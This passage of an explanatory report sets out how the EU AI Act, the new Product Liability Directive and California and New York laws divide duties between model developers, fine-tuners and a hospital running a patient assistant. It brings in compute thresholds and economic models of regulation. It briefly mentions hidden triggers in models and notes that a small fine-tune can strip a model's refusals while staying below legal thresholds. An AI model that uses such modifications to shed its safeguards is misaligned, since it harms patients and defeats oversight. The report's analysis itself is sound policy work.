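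This is more than many developers publish, including Google and OpenAI, so a hospital that builds on one of their newer models in the EU can ask for basic facts such as the model's size. But the list leaves out much of what the hospital would like to know, such as how the developer searched for hidden triggers or whether the training data included medical benchmarks. It also doesn't require the developer to give notice before retiring a model. If the hospital buys a finished assistant, the developer owes this documentation to the software company, not the hospital.

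Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the documentation, as long as the licence is truly free, the weights and architecture are public, and the model does not pose "systemic risk". They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A hospital that downloads a model under Apache 2.0 may therefore have less right to information than one that pays to use a model through an interface.

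The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, even if the model is open. These duties concern harm to society as a whole, so they would do little about wrong advice on blood thinners.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A hospital that doesn't get the documentation it is owed can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

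The AI Office supervises an AI system if the same company or group made both the system and its model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A national authority supervises an assistant that a hospital builds on somebody else's model. If that assistant gave dangerous advice, the national authority would examine the hospital's work and a different authority would examine the model developer's.

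### When an assistant counts as high-risk

The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. The Act lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk, including sorting emergency patients by urgency. A system is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. An assistant that only sends out preparation sheets probably falls into neither group, but one that interprets test results is probably a medical device.

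One of the hospital's own safeguards could also make the assistant high-risk, because a classifier that sends messages about chest pain to a nurse sorts patients by urgency. The Act makes an exception for AI that only does preparatory work for a human decision. But Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a specific recommendation or evaluation goes beyond preparation. Marking a message "urgent" looks like an evaluation. Dropping the classifier to avoid the rules would be a mistake, but the hospital should get legal advice on it well before December 2027.

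The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and security, make human oversight possible, and put it through a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against the Act's requirements. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents. A hospital that built its own assistant has both sets of duties.

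Some duties apply even if the assistant isn't high-risk. Every deployer must take steps to help its staff understand AI, although under the Omnibus nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. The Omnibus also lets deployers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, but only where this is strictly necessary to detect harmful bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. The hospital could use this permission to check whether real patients from some groups get worse answers, but it wouldn't need the permission to test the assistant on invented messages with different names and religions.

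Under Article 25, somebody else takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if they put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that uses a general chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The technology hardly changes, but the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of what it uses the technology for.

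The law is less clear when staff decide on their own to use a general assistant this way. Schnurr imagines a personnel department whose employees use one to summarise CVs and compare candidates, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would both benefit from a narrow reading, supported the series in which the paper appeared. But the problem is real, since a busy nurse might easily paste ten messages into a general chatbot and ask which to answer first.

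When the provider changes in this way, the original provider must help the new one. Under the Omnibus, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Commission's draft guidance gives companies a strong reason to state this because, according to Mayer Brown, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. Companies may therefore rule out medical uses in their terms, in which case the hospital would lose its right to their help.

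Another paragraph of Article 25 partly makes up for this by requiring anyone who supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider what information and help they will give. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March 2026 that parliamentary officials wanted to extend such duties to model providers and penalise breaches. The final Omnibus names AI models and allows fines.

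*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that this paragraph of the law exempts free open-source tools but not general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the requirement will work for downloaded weights, since the hospital may never have had contact with the developer. Schnurr raises a similar problem with online services that an AI agent finds and uses while it works, because the company behind the service may not know it has become a supplier.

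The hospital can't rely on Article 25 yet, because the Omnibus postponed it along with the other high-risk rules. Once in force, the rules won't apply to high-risk systems already in service until someone significantly changes their design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This grace period could be short for an assistant built on a rented model, because replacing a retired model may well count as a significant change.

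Once the rules apply, replacing the model could also mean repeating the conformity assessment. This is required if the change was not planned for in the first assessment and affects the system's compliance or purpose. The hospital should therefore describe in the first assessment how it will test and replace models.

An update to one AI system can cause problems in another, even if neither has undergone a substantial modification. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. If the first system's provider recalibrates the score, the alarm may become less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm system. The two systems need to be tested together, but the Act does not clearly assign responsibility for this.

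### When modifying a model makes someone its provider

A party that fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new model and take on the duties in Article 53. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

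Adapters often don't know how much computation the developer used. For those who can't estimate it either, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives the fallback thresholds:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training computation known, or possible to estimate | One third of that figure |
| Unknown, model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
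| Unknown, any other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

Suppose an adapter spends 10^21 operations on fine-tuning a model that took 5 × 10^24 to train:

10^21 ÷ (5 × 10^24) = 0.0002, or 0.02 per cent

The adapter would need almost 1,700 times as much training to reach one third. The hospital's fine-tuning run used 9 × 10^18 operations, about a hundredth of the adapter's.

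The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If the adapter spent 10^23 operations on the same model, this would be only 2 per cent of the original training compute, but three times the lower fallback threshold. An adapter planning a large run should therefore estimate the original model's training compute, at roughly six operations per weight per token. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K2.5, the estimate should include only the weights used for each token.

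Cursor's Composer 2 is at the other extreme. If three quarters of its computation was Cursor's own and one quarter came from the base, the modification took three times as much as the original training:

0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, and 3 ÷ ⅓ = 9

That is nine times the threshold, but it does not settle whether Cursor is legally the provider of a new model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the actual test is whether the change is significant, which has to be judged case by case. A vice-president's estimate of "about a quarter" is also weaker evidence than accounts showing which training runs it includes. And Cursor could argue that a model specialised in programming does not count as general-purpose,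 although it would have to explain why, given that the model can write ordinary English.

Cursor might even have heavier duties. If Kimi K2.5 took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, like the model in the first case, then Composer 2 took 2 × 10^25 in total, twice the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) quotes the Act as counting the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, which suggests that Moonshot's share would count too. But the figure for Kimi is only an assumption.

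If Cursor is a provider, its documentation duties cover only the changes it made and the new data it used. This is sensible because Cursor can't document data that Moonshot never showed it. But anyone building on Composer 2 would also need Moonshot's documentation. The threshold applies only to those who modify someone else's model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computation it takes.

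The amount of computation used to adapt a model is a reasonable sign of added ability but a poor guide to lost safeguards, since even a small fine-tune on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 1,600 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 4 × 10^16 operations. The lowest threshold is more than 800,000 times higher, so an adapter could remove most of a model's refusals without coming near it. An adapter could also use a third of the original computation to teach a model to write better software without weakening its safeguards.

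The ban that began on 2 December 2026 avoids this problem because it depends on what a system does, regardless of the amount of training. It forbids supplying an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems with another purpose if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with them and the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. The people who run undressing tools on Hugging Face's Spaces are obvious targets, but it is less clear whether Hugging Face itself counts as a provider of those tools.

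### Who pays when a patient is harmed

The AI Act provides for fines but not for compensation. An injured patient would seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Patients must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anybody was careless.

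If the assistant tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner and the patient has a stroke, the hospital may be liable as the manufacturer of the finished product. Under the directive, manufacturers include those who develop a product for their own use. Public funding would probably not protect the hospital. In the 2001 Veedfald case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a public hospital service could be liable for a defective fluid it had made for flushing a donor kidney.

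The developer may be liable too, as the maker of a component. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. This helps patients in AI cases, because they don't have to show whether the bad advice came from the developer's data or the hospital's. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if they refuse. A hospital that has kept its logs can more easily defend itself and recover money from the developer.

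Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part their modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on almost any subject. A company that sells a medical version of Llama should keep the original weights, so it can show whether Llama gave the same bad answer before the modification.

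The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If the hospital builds on a university's model, the hospital may therefore be the only party the patient can sue. It is less clear whether this exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service. Contracts can't remove a patient's rights, but they can affect who ultimately pays. For example, a hospital that signs away its claims against a very small software company can't later recover from that company what it paid the patient.

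Courts also have to decide whether bad advice is a product defect. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive still excludes mere information. An assistant's answer seems different, because the software produces it for one patient in response to their question, but the hospital's lawyers would certainly cite the 2021 ruling.

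Each member state must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, so the hospital needs to check what its own country has done. If the country is late, a patient suing a private company can't rely on the directive directly, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A patient suing a public hospital may be able to rely on the directive directly. Countries can differ on whether a manufacturer escapes liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would matter greatly if the harm came from a hidden trigger that no available test could find.

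### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. All of these developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents.

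SB 53 counts the computation used to train the original model together with a developer's own fine-tuning, so a developer adapting someone else's model could in principle reach the threshold. Composer 2, at the assumed 2 × 10^25 operations, would reach a fifth of it. The hospital's fine-tuning would add almost nothing to the total for a 10-billion-weight model. Unlike EU law, SB 53 doesn't require developers to give documentation to those who build on their models, although they can read the public report.

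Two narrower laws would also apply to a hospital in California. Under AB 3030, health facilities that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed professional has reviewed the message, or if the message concerns only administrative matters such as appointments. AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It doesn't set a rule for how a court should divide the blame among these parties.

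### Three ways to deal with people who modify models

Williams and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the risks from modified models. Governments could regulate the people who modify models, make the original developers responsible for reducing those risks, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance.

A government that regulates modifiers could require them to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents. This puts the duty on whoever made the change, who should know most about it. But modifiers range from individuals to large companies, so the government would need a way to identify the few whose changes matter. The EU's one-third threshold is one way to do this and takes very little effort to apply, but it leaves out almost everyone who weakens a model's refusals.

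Original developers are fewer and richer than those who adapt their models, so they are easier to regulate. The law could require them to build in safeguards or limit what customers may change. This works quite well for hosted fine-tuning but badly for downloaded weights, and a strict rule might lead developers to stop publishing weights. Williams and colleagues also warn that a regulator with powers only over original developers might be unable to step in if a developer's precautions failed.

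Liability and guidance put the smallest burden on harmless projects. The prospect of paying damages should make a hospital careful, because it is insured, has a reputation to protect and can be found. But that prospect does little to deter an anonymous person who uploads a model without safeguards, and no ordinary company could pay the damages from a catastrophe.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing voluntary guidance, covering modification risks in any rules for original developers, and preparing targeted duties for modifiers in case the first two steps are not enough. This order is sensible, but the duties should depend on what a modification does as well as how much computation it took. For example, someone who deliberately removes a capable model's refusals could have to test it for dangerous abilities before publishing it, while a hospital that shortens its assistant's answers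 would not.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

Most of these proposals would give responsibility to whoever can control the risk. In its introduction to Schnurr's papers, which include *Rules for high risk AI systems under the AI Act*, the Brussels research centre CERRE, their publisher, says that responsibility should follow "the actors best placed to manage risk". *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* adds foreseeability, benefit and ability to control as grounds for dividing duties. The idea is attractive because fining a hospital for failing to filter data it has never seen would be pointless.

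A company's effort depends partly on what it expects others to do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines this using a mathematical model with two companies. A "generalist" develops a technology with some level of safety and performance. A "specialist" then improves it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

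They find that a weak safety minimum imposed only on the adapter can make the final product less safe than no regulation at all. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without regulation the developer provides 5 units of safety and the adapter adds 2, for a total of 7. If the developer provided only 3, the adapter would still add just 2 and the product would sell badly, so the developer has a reason to provide 5. Now suppose a law requires the adapter to bring the product's total to at least 6, which it already exceeds. The developer can then cut its share to 3, knowing that the adapter must add 3 to comply, and the total falls to 6.

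Suitable minimum safety standards for both companies prevent this, and in the theoretical model they can leave both companies better off than without regulation, because each can count on the other's effort. This is a good argument against relying only on rules for the final use, but the result is still theoretical and assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimums. A real developer also has thousands of customers and is unlikely to redesign its model for one hospital, though it might if every medical customer in Europe had the same legal duty.

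The AI Act regulates both the model's developer and the provider of the high-risk system built on it, but for medical safety it is closer than it first appears to the risky arrangement of regulating only the provider. The developer of a model below the systemic-risk level must supply documents but doesn't have to meet a minimum standard for medical advice. Above that level, the developer must address large-scale risks, which don't include ordinary mistakes about medicines. The provider must make the assistant accurate enough for patients. The backfiring effect should be small if this requirement is demanding, but if assessors accept a low standard, developers could leave more of the safety work to hospitals.

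*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) finds a related problem with rules on prices. In the model, one developer offers hosted fine-tuning to two competing companies, which prepare their own data, pay to train on it and sell the results to consumers. More price competition between the two companies lowers their prices but also reduces what they earn from improving their products.

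Suppose a company earns €1 on each consultation it sells, and spending €60,000 on cleaner training data would let it sell 100,000 more. The company would profit from the spending, because the extra sales would bring in €100,000. If competition cut its margin to 50 cents, those sales would bring in only €50,000, and the company would leave the data as it was.

Qian and colleagues find that policies to increase price competition benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when these costs are low. A price policy that used to work may therefore stop working as computing gets cheaper. Policies that strengthen competition on quality, for instance by stopping companies from exaggerating what their AI can do, always benefit consumers in the economic model. They also raise the developer's profits and lower those of the companies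 that build on its foundation model.

This economic model measures consumers' benefit from quality and price, not safety, and patients don't usually choose a hospital based on its chatbot's price. It also leaves out adapters who download weights. But it shows that a rule aimed at one party can change how much work another puts into the AI model, even when the rule doesn't cover that work.

Each party should therefore be responsible for what it controls. The developer should answer for its training data and tests, and the hospital for its instructions, its filters and what it lets the assistant do. Where both can reduce the same risk, such as wrong advice about medicines, each should have to meet a minimum standard whatever the other does. Responsibility should also depend on the control a party had when it made its decision. Otherwise a developer could escape responsibility for a dangerous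 model by publishing the weights, because it would no longer control the model.
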